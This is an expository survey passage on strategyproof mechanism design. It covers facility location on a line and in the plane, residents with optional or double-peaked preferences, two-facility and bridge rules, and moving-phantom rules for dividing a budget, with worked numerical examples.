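A planner may care more about the resident who fares worst than about the total. If everyone wants the facility nearby, she would minimize the longest walk. Any rule that builds between the two outermost residents has a ratio of at most 2 for this objective, because nobody walks further than the distance between those two residents, and one of them must walk at least half that distance wherever the facility is built.

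Procaccia and Tennenholtz prove that a strategyproof rule needs a lottery to achieve a ratio below 2. Suppose a rule without one had a ratio below 2, and two residents lived at 0 and 1. The rule would have to put the facility at some site $z$ strictly between them, because anywhere else would make one of them walk at least 1, while the midpoint would make each walk only 1/2. If the second resident lived at $z$ instead, the rule would have to put the facility strictly between 0 and $z$ for the same reason. She could then move the facility to $z$ by claiming to live at 1, so the rule would not be strategyproof.

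A randomized rule reduces the ratio to 3/2 by choosing the leftmost home with probability 1/4, the rightmost with probability 1/4, and the midpoint between them with probability 1/2. With peaks at 30, 40 and 50, the facility goes to 30, 40 or 50, and the first resident's expected distance is 10. If she reported 10, the midpoint would move to her home at 30, but the leftmost site would move to 10, so her expected distance would still be 10. In general, if she exaggerates by $d$, the midpoint moves by $d/2$, which reduces her expected distance by at most $d/4$, and the leftmost site moves $d$ away from her, which increases it by $d/4$. She therefore can't gain by exaggerating.

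No strategyproof lottery on a line can guarantee an expected longest walk of less than 3/2 times the best possible. Suppose residents live at 0 and 1. Wherever the facility goes, their distances to it add up to at least 1, so one of them, say the one at 1, has an expected distance of at least 1/2. If she claimed to live at 2, the facility's expected distance from 1 would still have to be at least 1/2, or she would gain by lying. The same holds when the residents really live at 0 and 2, because the lottery receives the same reports. The best site is then 1, where the longest walk is 1, and every unit of distance from that site adds a unit to the longest walk. The expected longest walk is therefore at least 3/2.

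The planner can do better if she can build off the line. Nguyễn and colleagues treat the homes of two residents as opposite corners of a square and toss a coin to choose between the other two corners. If the residents live at (0, 0) and (10, 0), the facility goes to (5, 5) or (5, −5), about 7.1 units from each of them. The midpoint would be 5 units away, so the ratio is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. If the second resident claims to live at (12, 0), the possible sites move to (6, 6) and (6, −6). These are closer to her real home east to west but farther north to south, and her distance rises to about 7.2. Earlier researchers had conjectured that the facility should stay on the line between the two residents, which would have made 1.5 the limit in the plane too. However, the advantage disappears in spaces with many dimensions, where the best ratio for large groups approaches 2.

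For dislikers, a strategyproof rule without a lottery can't guarantee the worst-off resident anything. Such a rule has at most two sites in its range, and Feigenbaum and Sethuraman place at least one disliker at each. Whichever site the rule picks, someone lives there and has a utility of 0, although a third site would have given everyone more. A coin toss between the ends also leaves someone with 0 if dislikers live at both. Feigenbaum and Sethuraman prove that every strategyproof lottery has a ratio of at least 3/2 for maximising the lowest utility, but they give no strategyproof lottery with a finite ratio. Anastasiadis and Deligkas showed that a planner who knew where everyone lived could maximise the lowest utility exactly.

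### Two favourite sites and a private home

Cole and Jangir studied residents with two favourite sites, one on each side of their home, and assumed that homes were public and preferred distances private. In *Facility Location with Double-peaked Preferences*, Filos-Ratsikas, Li and colleagues (2015) instead assume that homes are private and that everyone has the same publicly known preferred distance $b$. A resident's cost is a constant $c$ plus the distance from the school to the nearer of her two favourites.

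Suppose $b=10$, residents live at 0, 20 and 30, and the planner builds a school at the median resident's right-hand favourite. The school goes to 30, which is the third resident's home and 10 units from both of her favourites. If she claims to live at 10, the median reported home becomes 10 and the school goes to 20, one of her favourites.

Tossing a coin between the median resident's two favourite sites removes the reason to lie. If everyone is honest, the school goes to 10 or 30, each of which is 10 units from the third resident's nearer favourite. If she claims to live at 10, the school goes to 0, which is 20 units from her nearer favourite, or to 20, which is one of her favourites. Her expected distance is still 10 units, because the two possible sites always move together and her gain at one is offset by her loss at the other.

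This lottery has a ratio of $1+b/c$ for total cost. At least one of the best sites lies between the median resident's two favourites, which are $2b$ apart. If that site is $\delta$ from the left favourite, it is $2b-\delta$ from the right one. Moving the school from there to the left favourite adds at most $\delta$ to anyone's cost, and moving it to the right one adds at most $2b-\delta$, so the coin toss adds at most $b$ to anyone's expected cost. Since everyone's cost is at least $c$, the expected total is at most $1+b/c$ times the minimum.

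Without a lottery, the planner could build at the leftmost resident's left-hand favourite. That resident has no reason to lie, and a false report by anyone else could only move the school further left, away from both of that person's favourites. But if one resident lives far to the left of all the others, the total cost is almost $n-1$ times the best possible. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that, for two residents, this rule and its mirror image are the only deterministic strategyproof rules that treat residents equally and, when all the homes shift by the same amount, shift the school by that amount too. For any even number of residents, no rule with these properties has a ratio below $1+b/c$, so none of them beats the lottery. Such rules are also never group strategyproof in the stricter sense, which rules out even joint lies that help only some members of the group.

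### A second school beside an old one

A town may already have a school and want to add another. Qin, Fang and Liu (2026) study this problem in *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Games Under a Prelocated Facility*. They put the old school at 0 and assume that everyone wants a school nearby and uses the nearer one. Suppose residents live at −3 and 4, and the planner wants to make the longest walk as short as possible. The best plan is to build the new school at 4, which leaves the resident at −3 walking 3 units to the old one. But if she claims to live at −5, the planner builds the new school there and she walks only 2 units.

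Under their rule, the new school is built on the same side of the old school as the resident who lives furthest from it. It goes at her home or at twice the distance of the furthest resident on the other side, whichever is further out. In the example, the new school goes to 6, and the longest walk is still 3. If the resident at −3 claims to live at −5, the new school goes to −8, which is too far from her to be useful. The rule has a ratio of 2 for the longest walk, the lowest possible for any strategyproof rule without a lottery.

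For total distance, the same rule can do very badly. Suppose the old school is at 0, 99 residents live at 1, and one lives at −1. A new school at 1 would reduce the total distance to 1. The rule builds it at 2, which shortens nobody's trip, so the total stays at 100. With $n$ residents, the ratio is $n$. Qin and colleagues prove that no strategyproof rule without a lottery has a ratio below 1.5, and they suspect that the limit grows with $n$. A lottery from earlier work, which builds at a resident's home with probability proportional to her distance from the old school, keeps the ratio at 6 or less.

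They also propose an *improvement ratio*, which divides the largest improvement a new school could bring by the improvement the rule achieves. If residents live at 1 and 2, the longest walk is 2 without a new school and 0.5 with one at the best site, 1.5. The rule builds at 2, which leaves a longest walk of 1. That is twice the best possible, but the rule shortens the longest walk by 1 out of a possible 1.5, for an improvement ratio of 1.5. This is the rule's worst improvement ratio for the longest walk, and no strategyproof rule without a lottery guarantees a better one. For total distance, the rule can look worse under the new measure, because it achieves no improvement at all in the town of 100 residents.

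### How much a ratio tells the planner

A ratio depends on where the planner puts zero on the utility scale. If she gave each liker 2 minus her distance, the likers at 1/2 and 1 would have a total of 2.5 with the facility at 0 and 3.5 at the best site. The ratio would fall from 3 to 1.4, although nobody's preferences had changed. The ratio also depends on whether she measures utility or distance. If all the residents are likers at 1/2, a facility at 0 gives them half of the best total utility on the original scale, but the ratio of total distances is infinite because the best total distance is zero. In the double-peaked model, the guarantee of $1+b/c$ grows without bound as $c$ approaches zero, but the lottery's extra cost never exceeds $nb$. This is a good reason to report the difference as well, as Cole and Jangir do.

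The totals also treat a unit of distance as equally important to everyone. Zou and Li argue that likers and dislikers are comparable because both have utilities between zero and the length of the street. But that shared range comes from how they wrote the formulas and doesn't show that distance matters equally to both. Suppose two likers and one disliker live at 0, and distance matters ten times as much to the disliker. The vote puts the facility at 0, for a total utility of 2. At 1 the total would be 10, so the guarantee of a third no longer holds. When preference types are private, the planner can't solve this by giving each disliker ten votes, because a liker at 0 would claim to be a disliker at 1, who also wants the facility at 0.

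Without the assumption about distance, some of the lotteries aren't even strategyproof. With peaks at 30, 40 and 50, the first resident can't reduce her expected distance by misreporting under Procaccia and Tennenholtz's lottery. But suppose she will use the facility only if it is within five units of her home. An honest report gives her a usable site with probability 1/4, and reporting 10 raises this to 1/2. The vote between the ends doesn't have this problem, since residents only need to know which end they prefer.

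A ratio describes the worst case, which may be rare. In a large town where likers and dislikers are both spread evenly along the street, the average utility is 1/2 with the facility at either end and $1/4+s/2$ with it in the middle, where $s$ is the share of residents who are likers. When likers are a minority, the ends are the best sites, so the vote achieves the best total. When 60 per cent are likers, the best total is only 1.1 times what the vote achieves, and even when everyone is a liker, it is 1.5 times.

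Ranking rules by their ratios can therefore mislead a planner. The coin toss has a ratio of 2 and the vote a ratio of 3. But if all the residents are dislikers who live at 0, the vote puts the facility at the far end, while the coin toss puts it next to them half the time. In the earlier prison vote among residents A to E, the majority chose the end with the larger total distance, 270, whereas a coin toss would have averaged 250. Nguyễn and colleagues report that attempts to look beyond the worst case and rules that use predictions the planner can't fully trust have both helped revive interest in these problems.

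## Two or more facilities and residents who need different ones

When a town builds a school and a library, all the residents may want the buildings they use close to home, but some need only the school, some only the library, and some both. Researchers call these *optional preferences*. A resident doesn't care where a facility goes if she doesn't need it. She can also lie in a new way, by hiding a need or inventing one. In this section, a resident's type is the set of facilities she needs or, later, the way she combines her distances to them.

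### Sum, maximum and minimum

If a resident needs one facility, her cost is her distance from it. If she needs several, her cost depends on how she uses them. Let resident $i$ live at $x_i$ and need the facilities in the set $T_i$, and let facility $j$ stand at $y_j$. The three usual versions of her cost are

$$\sum_{j \in T_i} |x_i - y_j|, \qquad \max_{j \in T_i} |x_i - y_j|, \qquad \min_{j \in T_i} |x_i - y_j|.$$

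*Mechanism Design for Bridge Location with Optional Preferences* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example of each. A parent who takes children to a kindergarten and a school every morning cares about the sum. A firm that needs materials from two warehouses to complete an order has to wait for the slower delivery, so it cares about the maximum. A commuter who can use either of two subway stations cares about the minimum.

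If the home or firm is at 4 and the facilities are at 1 and 9, the parent's cost is 8, the firm's is 5 and the commuter's is 3. The parent would benefit from moving either facility one unit closer, the commuter only from moving the nearer one to 2, and the firm only from moving the farther one to 8.

### Hiding a need

Three residents live at 1, 2 and 5, which are also the only available sites. The planner knows where they live and asks which of two facilities, A and B, they need. The facilities can't share a site. A goes to the median home of the residents who ask for it, or to the left of the two middle homes if an even number ask. B follows the same rule for the residents who ask for it, but if A has taken that site, B goes to the next free site on the right.

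All three residents need A, and the resident at 2 also needs B. Her cost is the sum of her distances.

| What the resident at 2 asks for | Site of A | Site of B | Her cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 5 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| only B | 1 | 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

If the planner were building only one facility, no resident could gain by lying under either median. Her lie works here because asking for A puts A on the site where she wants B. By hiding her need for A, she accepts a short walk to A and avoids a long walk to B.

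### Two facilities on a row of sites

Serafino and Ventre introduced a model of this problem in *Heterogeneous Facility Location without Money* (2016). The street is a row of numbered sites with at most one resident at each. The planner knows where every resident lives but not which facilities each one needs, and must put two facilities on different sites. A resident's cost is the sum of the distances to the facilities they need, and the planner aims to keep the residents' total cost low.

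The TwoExtremes rule builds facility A at the home of the leftmost resident who asks for it and facility B at the home of the rightmost resident who asks for it. If the two homes are the same, it moves one facility to a neighbouring site. Its approximation ratio for $n$ residents is at most $n-1$. The guarantee is weak because the outermost resident may live far from everyone else who needs the facility.

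*On Discrete Truthful Heterogeneous Two-Facility Location* (Kanellopoulos, Voudouris and Zhang, 2021) replaced this ratio with a constant, 17/4. If the street has empty sites, its rule puts A at the median home of those who ask for it, and B at the empty site closest to the median home of those who ask for B. The two can't end up on the same site, because A goes to an occupied site and B to an empty one. If there are no empty sites, the rule ignores the reports and puts the facilities next to each other in the middle of the street.

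The empty site may be far from the people who need B. Suppose six residents live at sites 1 to 6 and site 7 is empty. The residents at sites 1 to 3 need only B, and those at sites 4 to 6 need only A. The rule puts A at 5 and B at 7, so the total distance from residents to the facilities they need is 17. With B at 2, the total would be 4.

No strategyproof rule without a lottery has a ratio below 4/3. The proof by Kanellopoulos and colleagues uses three residents at sites 1, 2 and 3. If they all need both facilities, at least one facility must go to an end of the street, say B to site 3. Now suppose the resident at 3 needs only B. The rule must still put B at 3, because otherwise she could get it there by claiming to need both. The total cost is then at least 4, but it would be 3 with A at 1 and B at 2.

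Serafino and Ventre found a lottery that avoids this problem. It always achieves the lowest expected total and gives nobody a reason to lie. When all three residents in the example need both facilities, the lowest total is 5, and four plans achieve it, each with one facility at 2 and the other at an end. If the planner picks one of the four with equal probability, B goes to 2 with probability 1/2 and to 1 and 3 with probability 1/4 each, so the resident at 3 is one unit from B on average. If she needs only B and says so, B goes to 2, which is also one unit away, so she gains nothing by claiming to need both.

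Kanellopoulos and colleagues also studied the largest individual cost. Their rule divides the occupied part of the street in half. If both halves contain people who need each facility, the facilities go to the two sites on either side of the dividing line. If only one half needs A, A goes to the middle of that half and B to the first site across the line. If one half needs only A and the other only B, each facility goes to the middle of the half that needs it. A resident who hides a need can't bring that facility closer, and may send it into the other half. The rule's ratio is 2, and no strategyproof rule without a lottery can do better.

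### A rule that reserves sites

Kanellopoulos and Voudouris (2026), in *Discrete Truthful Heterogeneous Two-Facility Location*, found rules that achieve the ratio of 4/3 for the total cost, assuming that every resident needs at least one of the two facilities. For seven or more residents, they use a rule called Parity-Median:

1. Reserve the odd-numbered sites for A and the even-numbered sites for B.
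2. For each facility, find the median home of the residents who ask for it. If their number is even, take the whole stretch between the two middle homes.
3. Build the facility at the reserved site closest to that home or stretch. If several are equally close, take the leftmost.
4. If nobody asks for a facility, build it at a reserved site fixed in advance.

Suppose seven residents live at sites 1 to 7. The residents at 1, 2 and 3 need A, and those at 3 to 7 need B. The median home for A is 2, which is even, so A goes to 1. The median home for B is 5, which is odd, so B goes to 4. The residents' total distance is 3 to A and 7 to B. With A at 2 and B at 5, these distances would be 2 and 6, so the rule gives a combined distance of 10 instead of 8.

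The resident at 3 needs both facilities. If she hides her need for A, A stays at 1. If she hides her need for B, the middle homes for B become 5 and 6, and B moves from 4 to 6, which is three units from her home instead of one.

Hiding a need never helps a resident. Let $z$ be the site of A when she asks for it and $z'$ its site when she doesn't. Among the sites reserved for A, $z'$ minimizes the total distance from the other people who ask for A, so their total distance to $z'$ is no greater than to $z$. If $z'$ were also closer to her, the whole group, including her, would have a smaller total distance to $z'$ than to $z$. That is impossible, because the planner chose $z$ to minimize the group's total among the same reserved sites. If nobody else asks for A, an honest request gets her the closest reserved site.

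Inventing a need doesn't help either, because it can only move a facility she doesn't use. Her request for A also has no effect on B, because no site is open to both. In the example of the hidden need, it did affect B. If the planner had reserved sites 1 and 5 for A and site 2 for B, A would have gone to 1 and B to 2 when everyone was honest, so the resident at 2 would have had a cost of 1 without lying.

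The proof shows that a resident who hides a need never brings any facility she needs closer. The proof therefore also works if residents care about the maximum or minimum distance to the facilities they need, although the ratio of 4/3 applies to the sum of distances.

The rule's total distance is close to the minimum because neighbouring sites have opposite parity. If an even number of residents ask for a facility, the stretch between the middle two homes contains both odd and even sites, so the facility can go to one of its best sites. If the number is odd, the facility may have to move one site away from the median home. This adds one unit to the median resident's distance, while the other residents' gains and losses cancel out. The total distance for the two facilities is therefore at most 2 more than under the best plan. With seven or more residents, even the best plan has a total of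 at least 6, because only one resident can live right next to a given facility and only two can live one site away. The rule's total is therefore at most 8/6, or 4/3, times the best plan's.

For smaller groups, losing two units can be too much. Suppose six residents live at sites 1 to 6, and the first three need only A and the others only B. The best total is 4, but Parity-Median gives 6. Kanellopoulos and Voudouris add an exception that puts A at the second resident's home, site 2, which lowers the total to 5. The exception also has to cover some similar sets of reports, so that nobody can gain by lying to trigger or avoid it. They have separate exceptions for groups of four and five.

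Reserving sites also works on a network with junctions. For four or more residents, the planner reserves for A a set of sites that includes no two neighbours and can't take another site without including some. B gets the rest. Each site then has a neighbour in the other set, so neither facility has to move more than one step from its best site. The proof that honesty is best stays the same, but the loss can be greater than on a line. Moving a facility one step along a line brings it closer to everyone on one side, while moving it one step up one road from a junction of many takes it further from everyone on all the others.

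Kanellopoulos and Voudouris achieve a ratio of 2 on every connected network. They prove that no strategyproof rule without a lottery can achieve a ratio below 3/2 when one resident lives at each of four sites, a junction and its three neighbours.

| Objective | Serafino and Ventre | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost, no lottery | between 9/8 and $n-1$ | 4/3 on a line, between 3/2 and 2 on networks |
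| Total cost, with a lottery | 1 | |
| Largest cost, no lottery | between 3/2 and 3 | 2 |
| Largest cost, with a lottery | between 4/3 and 3/2 | |

### The farthest facility or the average

Residents who all need the same facilities can still care about different distances. In *Strategyproof Facility Location and Committee Selection*, Gruszecki and Anshelevich (2026) consider a town that builds $k$ facilities at sites chosen from a fixed list. Everyone uses all of them, but some residents care about the distance to the farthest one and others about the average distance. The model also applies to electing a committee, where some voters may want no member to be far from their views, while others care about the committee as a whole.

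If the planner knows where people live but not their types, she can treat everyone as if they cared about the average and choose the $k$ sites with the smallest total distances. Nobody can manipulate this rule, since the planner doesn't ask any questions. Its ratio is at most $3 - 2/k$, which is 2 for two facilities and 2.6 for five.

With two facilities, the ratio is at most $1 + r$, and so never exceeds 2, where $r$ is the share of residents who care about the farthest facility. A resident's distance from the farther facility exceeds her average distance by at most half the gap between the facilities. That gap is at most the sum of any resident's two distances, which is twice that resident's average. So a resident's farther distance is at most her own average plus anyone else's, and therefore at most her own average plus the town's average. Summing over all residents, the total cost is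 at most $1 + r$ times the total of the averages. The planner's sites minimise the total of the averages, which gives the bound on the ratio.

The planner can do better if she knows $r$, perhaps from a survey, even without knowing who belongs to which group. She could instead treat everyone as if they cared about the farthest facility, a rule with a ratio of at most $2/r - 1$. When $r$ is $\sqrt{3} - 1$, or about 73 per cent, both guarantees equal $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. If she uses the first rule below this share and the second above it, the ratio for two facilities is at most $\sqrt{3}$. For five facilities, knowing the share lowers the guarantee from 2.6 to about 2.43.

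Gruszecki and Anshelevich prove that no strategyproof rule without a lottery has a ratio below 1.186 when types are private. A town with two neighbouring sites at 0 and a third at 2 illustrates this. The planner has to build on two of the three sites, and of the 1,000 residents, 407 live at 0 and 593 at 2. Everyone at 0 wants both facilities there, whatever their type. A strategyproof rule therefore can't respond to what they say about their types, because they would all give whichever answer brought both facilities to 0.

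Let everyone at 2 care about the average.

| Type of the residents at 0 | Total with both facilities at 0 | Total with one at each end |
|---|---|---|
| average | 1,186 | 1,000 |
| farthest | 1,186 | 1,407 |

The planner must choose the same plan in both rows. If she puts both facilities at 0, the total in the first row is 1.186 times the best possible. If she puts one at each end, the total in the second row is about 1.186 times the best possible.

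The ratio is at most 3 if everyone lives on a line and both homes and types are private. The planner takes the median reported home and builds on the $k$ sites closest to it. A resident who lives to the left of the median can only move it right. Any site that drops out is then at least as close to her as the one that replaces it, so neither her average nor her farthest distance can fall.

When the list of sites is fixed, no strategyproof rule without a lottery can guarantee a ratio below 3, even for a single facility. For example, suppose the only sites are at 0 and 2. If 51 residents live at 0.99 and 49 live at 2, the median rule builds at 0, and the residents walk a total of about 148.5, compared with 51.5 if the facility were at 2. If the planner can build anywhere on the line and put several facilities in the same place, putting them all at the median home gives the lowest possible total.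 Each resident is then equally far from every facility, so her type doesn't matter.

The best possible ratio can be different when residents can change the list of sites. *Agent-Constrained Truthful Facility Location Games* (2024) studies a town that can build only at the homes residents report, so a lie can add one possible site and remove another. According to Gruszecki and Anshelevich, the best possible ratio in that setting is $k+1$ if everyone cares about the farthest facility, and between $2 - 1/k$ and 2 if everyone cares about the average.

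### When only the nearest facility matters

None of the guarantees for fixed sites gets worse as the town grows. This changes if some residents use only the facility closest to them. Gai, Liang and Wang (2024), in *Two-facility-location games with mixed types of agents*, study two facilities on a line when some residents care about the sum of their distances and others only about the smaller one. Gruszecki and Anshelevich report these bounds for $n$ residents:

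| What the planner doesn't know | Proven lower limit on the ratio | Ratio of the best known rule |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | $n-2$ | $n+2$ |
| Types | 7/6 | $2n+1$ |
| Both | $n-2$ | $2n+1$ |

If homes are private, the ratio has to grow with the number of residents. If only the types are private, a much better rule may still exist, since the lower bound is just 7/6.

This problem arises when only residents know where they live, even if everyone uses the nearest facility. Suppose one resident lives at 0, 98 live at 1 and one lives at 1,000. The best plan builds at 1 and 1,000, so only the resident at 0 walks, a distance of 1. Building at the two outermost homes is strategyproof, but then 98 people walk one unit each. Jia (2026) reports in *Product Gap Mechanisms for Multi-Facility Location* that with $n$ residents, this rule's total distance can be up to $n-2$ times the lowest possible total.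 The paper also reports that this worst-case ratio must grow with $n$ for any strategyproof rule without a lottery. With three or more facilities, no strategyproof rule that treats residents alike has a finite ratio unless it uses a lottery.

Lotteries help a lot here. One lottery draws a pair of residents, with probability proportional to the distance between their homes, and builds at both homes. In the town of 100 residents, it almost always selects one of the homes at 1 and the home at 1,000, so the expected total is about 3 instead of 98. Its ratio is at most 4. Jia lowers the ratio to about 3.52 by sometimes using an older lottery instead, which draws the first resident with equal probabilities and the second with probability proportional to her distance from the first.

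For three facilities, Jia draws three residents with a probability proportional to the product of the two gaps between their neighbouring homes, which gives a ratio of 6. The same method has a ratio of $2k$ for any number $k$ of facilities, but residents can gain by lying when there are four or more facilities.

### A bridge between two facilities

The nearest-facility version is also the hardest when the facilities already exist and the planner only has to connect them. Geng and colleagues study where to build a single bridge across a river with one facility on each bank. Residents' homes and needs are both private information, and crossing the bridge adds nothing to a resident's travel distance.

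Suppose a school is at 10 on the north bank and a kindergarten is at 0 on the south bank. A northern resident at 3 who needs the kindergarten walks 3 units if the bridge is anywhere from 0 to 3, because she passes it on the way. If the bridge is beyond 3, she has to walk there and back, so each unit beyond 3 adds two units to her walk. Similarly, a southern resident who needs the school has the shortest walk if the bridge is anywhere between her home and 10.

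Suppose northern residents at 3 and 8 need the kindergarten, and southern residents at 2, 6 and 9 need the school. The rule lists 0 and all five homes from left to right and counts one place more than the number of southern residents who need to cross. There are three, so the bridge goes at the fourth place, 6, which gives the lowest possible total. The resident at 3 would prefer the bridge further left. If she reports a home at 0, the bridge stays at 6, and if she hides her need to cross, it moves to 8.

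A resident who needs both facilities always walks to the one on her own bank. If she cares about the sum of the two trips, that walk adds a fixed amount to it, so the same rule still achieves the lowest total. If she cares about the maximum, the bridge affects her only when the trip across it is the longer one. In that case, the rule achieves the lowest total if the planner adjusts her place in the list to reflect this.

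In the minimum version, suppose the school and kindergarten are replaced by two subway stations. A northern commuter at 2 who can use either one walks 2 units to the southern station if the bridge is at 2 or further left. Her cost rises as the bridge moves right from 2 to 5. Beyond 5, she uses the northern station, 8 units away, so the bridge's position no longer affects her cost. Because costs like hers stop rising, balancing the residents on each side no longer minimises the total. Geng and colleagues give a rule with a ratio of 3 for this case and prove that no strategyproof rule without a lottery has a ratio below 2. For the largest individual cost, the best ratio is 5/3 in the sum and maximum versions and between 5/3 and 3 in the minimum version.

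### Keeping two facilities apart

A law may require a minimum distance between two facilities. Suppose everyone needs both and wants both nearby. A resident who cares about the sum of her distances to the two facilities is equally happy with every position of the pair that has her home between them. *Two-facility Location Games with Minimum Distance Requirement*, by Xu, Li and colleagues, shows that the planner can meet the requirement with the lowest possible total distance and give no one a reason to lie, provided the planner chooses carefully among the plans that achieve that total.

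A minimum distance between facilities causes more trouble when residents dislike them. *Truthful Two-Obnoxious-Facility Location Games with Optional Preferences and Minimum Distance Constraint* (Han, Liu and Fang, 2025) gives the example of a bar and a prison that must not be too close together. The planner knows whether each resident minds the bar, the prison or both, but not where she lives. A resident's utility is the sum of her distances from the facilities she minds.

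Without the minimum distance, the planner can hold a separate vote on each facility among the people who mind it, and put the facility at the end of the street that the majority prefers. Han and colleagues prove that this gives the residents at least a quarter of the best total utility. The two facilities don't affect each other, so applying the single-facility argument to each one improves the guarantee to a third.

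When the facilities must be a minimum distance apart, separate votes no longer work, because both votes might choose the same end. The planner instead compares the number of residents who mind both facilities with the larger of the two groups who mind only one. If at least as many mind both, those residents vote on which end gets one facility, and the other goes the minimum distance away. Otherwise, the larger single-facility group votes on which end gets the facility it minds, and the other facility goes to the opposite end. The guarantee falls to an eighth of the best total.

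Tossing a coin to decide which facility goes to which end guarantees half, for the same reason as with a single facility. This also places the two facilities as far apart as possible, so it satisfies any distance requirement the street is long enough to allow.

### Choosing through districts

*Constrained Distributed Heterogeneous Two-Facility Location Problems with Max-Variant Cost* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models a town in which each district nominates two sites from a fixed list, and the town then chooses two of the nominated sites. Every resident needs both facilities and cares about the distance to the farther one. The location of each resident's home is private information.

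In one strategyproof rule, each district nominates the two sites closest to its median resident, and the town takes the median of the nominations. If a resident to the left of her district's median misreports her location, she can only move the district's nominations to the right. This either leaves the final choice unchanged or moves it away from her.

The rule can select sites that suit only about a quarter of the residents: just over half the people in just over half the districts. Suppose the town has two sites at 0 and two at 2, and its districts are equally large. If that quarter of the residents live just to the left of 1 and everyone else lives at 2, the rule puts both facilities at 0. The average cost is about $\tfrac14 \times 1 + \tfrac34 \times 2 = 1.75$, compared with about 0.25 if both were at 2.

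Xu and colleagues prove that this rule has a worst-case ratio of 7 when the planner minimises the average cost across districts, and that no strategyproof rule of this two-step kind has a ratio below 3. When the planner minimises the largest individual cost in the town, the best possible ratio is exactly 3. When the planner minimises the average cost in the worst-off district, it is between about 3.56 and 4.24.

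## Beyond location: budgets, jobs and a shared AI model

Committees divide budgets, employers assign jobs, and AI companies train models on many people's judgements. The participants can misreport what they want, just as residents can when a town chooses a site, and the organiser often can't pay them to be honest. What the organiser can achieve depends on whether everyone sees the outcomes in the same order, whether the organiser knows each person's preference type, and whether each person cares only about their own part of the outcome.

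### Dividing a budget

Ann, Bea and Cal must divide a budget between health, schools and parks. Their ideal shares are:

| | Health | Schools | Parks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Bea | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Cal | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Median | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Each budget line is like a street from 0 to 1 on which every member has a peak, so the committee could take the median on each. But the three medians add up to 0.9, leaving a tenth of the budget unspent.

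Scaling up the medians to add up to 1 would give each line a third, but Ann could then gain by lying. Suppose each member judges a budget by its $\ell_1$ distance from her ideal, the sum of the absolute differences on all the lines. An equal split is 0.533 from Ann's ideal. If she reports (0.65, 0.25, 0.1), the medians become 0.3, 0.25 and 0.3, which scale up to about (0.353, 0.294, 0.353). This budget is only 0.506 from her ideal.

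Freeman, Pennock and colleagues found a better repair in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019), using phantom votes that move. With $n$ members, the rule starts with $n+1$ phantoms at 0 and gradually raises them, using the same phantoms on every line. The total of the medians rises with them from 0 and would eventually exceed 1, so the rule stops when the total is exactly 1. Different ways of raising the phantoms give different rules.

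In Freeman and colleagues' *independent markets* rule, the phantoms for three members are at 0, $t$, $2t$ and $3t$, and $t$ increases from 0. In the example, the three medians reach 0.3 when $t$ is 0.15 and stay there until $t$ passes 0.3. At $t = 1/3$, the phantoms are at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the median on every line is 1/3, and the committee has spent the whole budget.

The name comes from another way to calculate the result. Each budget line has its own imaginary market with three units for sale, and each member has one imaginary dollar to spend in each market. A member buys only if the price of a unit is below her ideal share for that line. The line's budget share is the price at which its market sells out. At a price of 1/3, the only buyer in each market is the member who wants a share of 0.6, and her dollar buys all three units, so each line gets 1/3 of the budget.

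To see why lying doesn't help, suppose Ann reports (0.5, 0.5, 0). If the phantoms stayed where they were, the share for schools would rise from 1/3 to 1/2 and the other two shares would stay the same. Ann's ideal share for schools is 0.3, so this would put the budget 1/6 further from her ideal. The total would also be 1/6 too high, so the phantoms have to move back down until the three shares have fallen by a total of 1/6. Even if every cut moved the budget towards Ann's ideal, the cuts would only make up for the 1/6 she had lost. The rule stops at (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), which is 0.6 from her ideal, compared with 0.533 if she is honest.

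The general proof has the same two steps. In the first, the phantoms stay fixed and each line has an ordinary phantom median, so a lie either leaves that median unchanged or moves it away from the member's ideal. In the second, the phantoms all move in one direction to restore the total. The resulting changes add up to no more than the harm to the member from the first step, so the member can't gain by lying.

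The second step relies on $\ell_1$ distance, because it assumes a gain on one line makes up for an equal loss on another. If members care about straight-line distance instead, they can sometimes gain by lying. Suppose two members have ideals (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). Independent markets gives (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). If the first member reports (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), the result is (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). Its $\ell_1$ distance from her ideal is still 0.2, but the straight-line distance falls from about 0.141 to 0.122.

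Budgets therefore meet two of the conditions that helped with a school. Everyone agrees on the order of the amounts on each line, and the planner assumes that everyone's preferences are single-peaked. The second condition can fail. Suppose the only lines are a bridge and parks, and the committee takes the median share for the bridge. Ann wants 0.2 and Bea wants 0.5. Cal wants to spend everything on the bridge, and his least favourite share is 0.7, which would pay for most of the bridge but leave it unfinished. If he truthfully reports 1, the bridge gets 0.5. If he reports 0, it gets 0.2, which he prefers because it wastes less money. Cal has a single-dipped preference, and the median fails for the same reason as it does for a dog park.

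### Fair shares and wasted money

The choice of phantoms also determines how a budget rule treats minorities. Suppose 100 voters want to spend everything on one school and 99 want to spend everything on another. The budget with the smallest total distance from the voters' ideals gives the first school everything. The independent markets rule gives the schools 100/199 and 99/199 of the budget. Freeman and colleagues call a rule *proportional* if it divides the budget this way whenever each voter wants to spend everything on one budget line.

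But independent markets isn't Pareto efficient. If two members want (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2), it chooses (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), although both would prefer (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). A different rule moves each phantom from 0 to 1 before starting the next. Freeman and colleagues show that this rule always minimises the total distance and is the only efficient moving-phantom rule. But it isn't proportional, and it gives the second school nothing.

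Brandt and colleagues proved that no strategyproof rule is both efficient and proportional under $\ell_1$ preferences, according to *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, 2026). *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025) reports that the same researchers found the properties compatible under a different model of preferences, so the conflict depends on how members compare budgets.

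Cembrano and colleagues also measure how much proportionality reduces total utility. They define a member's utility as the part of the budget that goes where she wants it, so Ann's utility from an equal split is 1/3 + 0.3 + 0.1, or about 0.73. Their own rule raises the phantoms one at a time but stops each at a different height. In every case, it achieves the highest total utility of any proportional moving-phantom rule. With $m$ budget lines, the best possible total is at most $(\sqrt{m}+1)/2$ times the rule's total, which is about 1.37 times for three lines and twice for nine. No proportional rule has a better guarantee that depends only on the number of lines.

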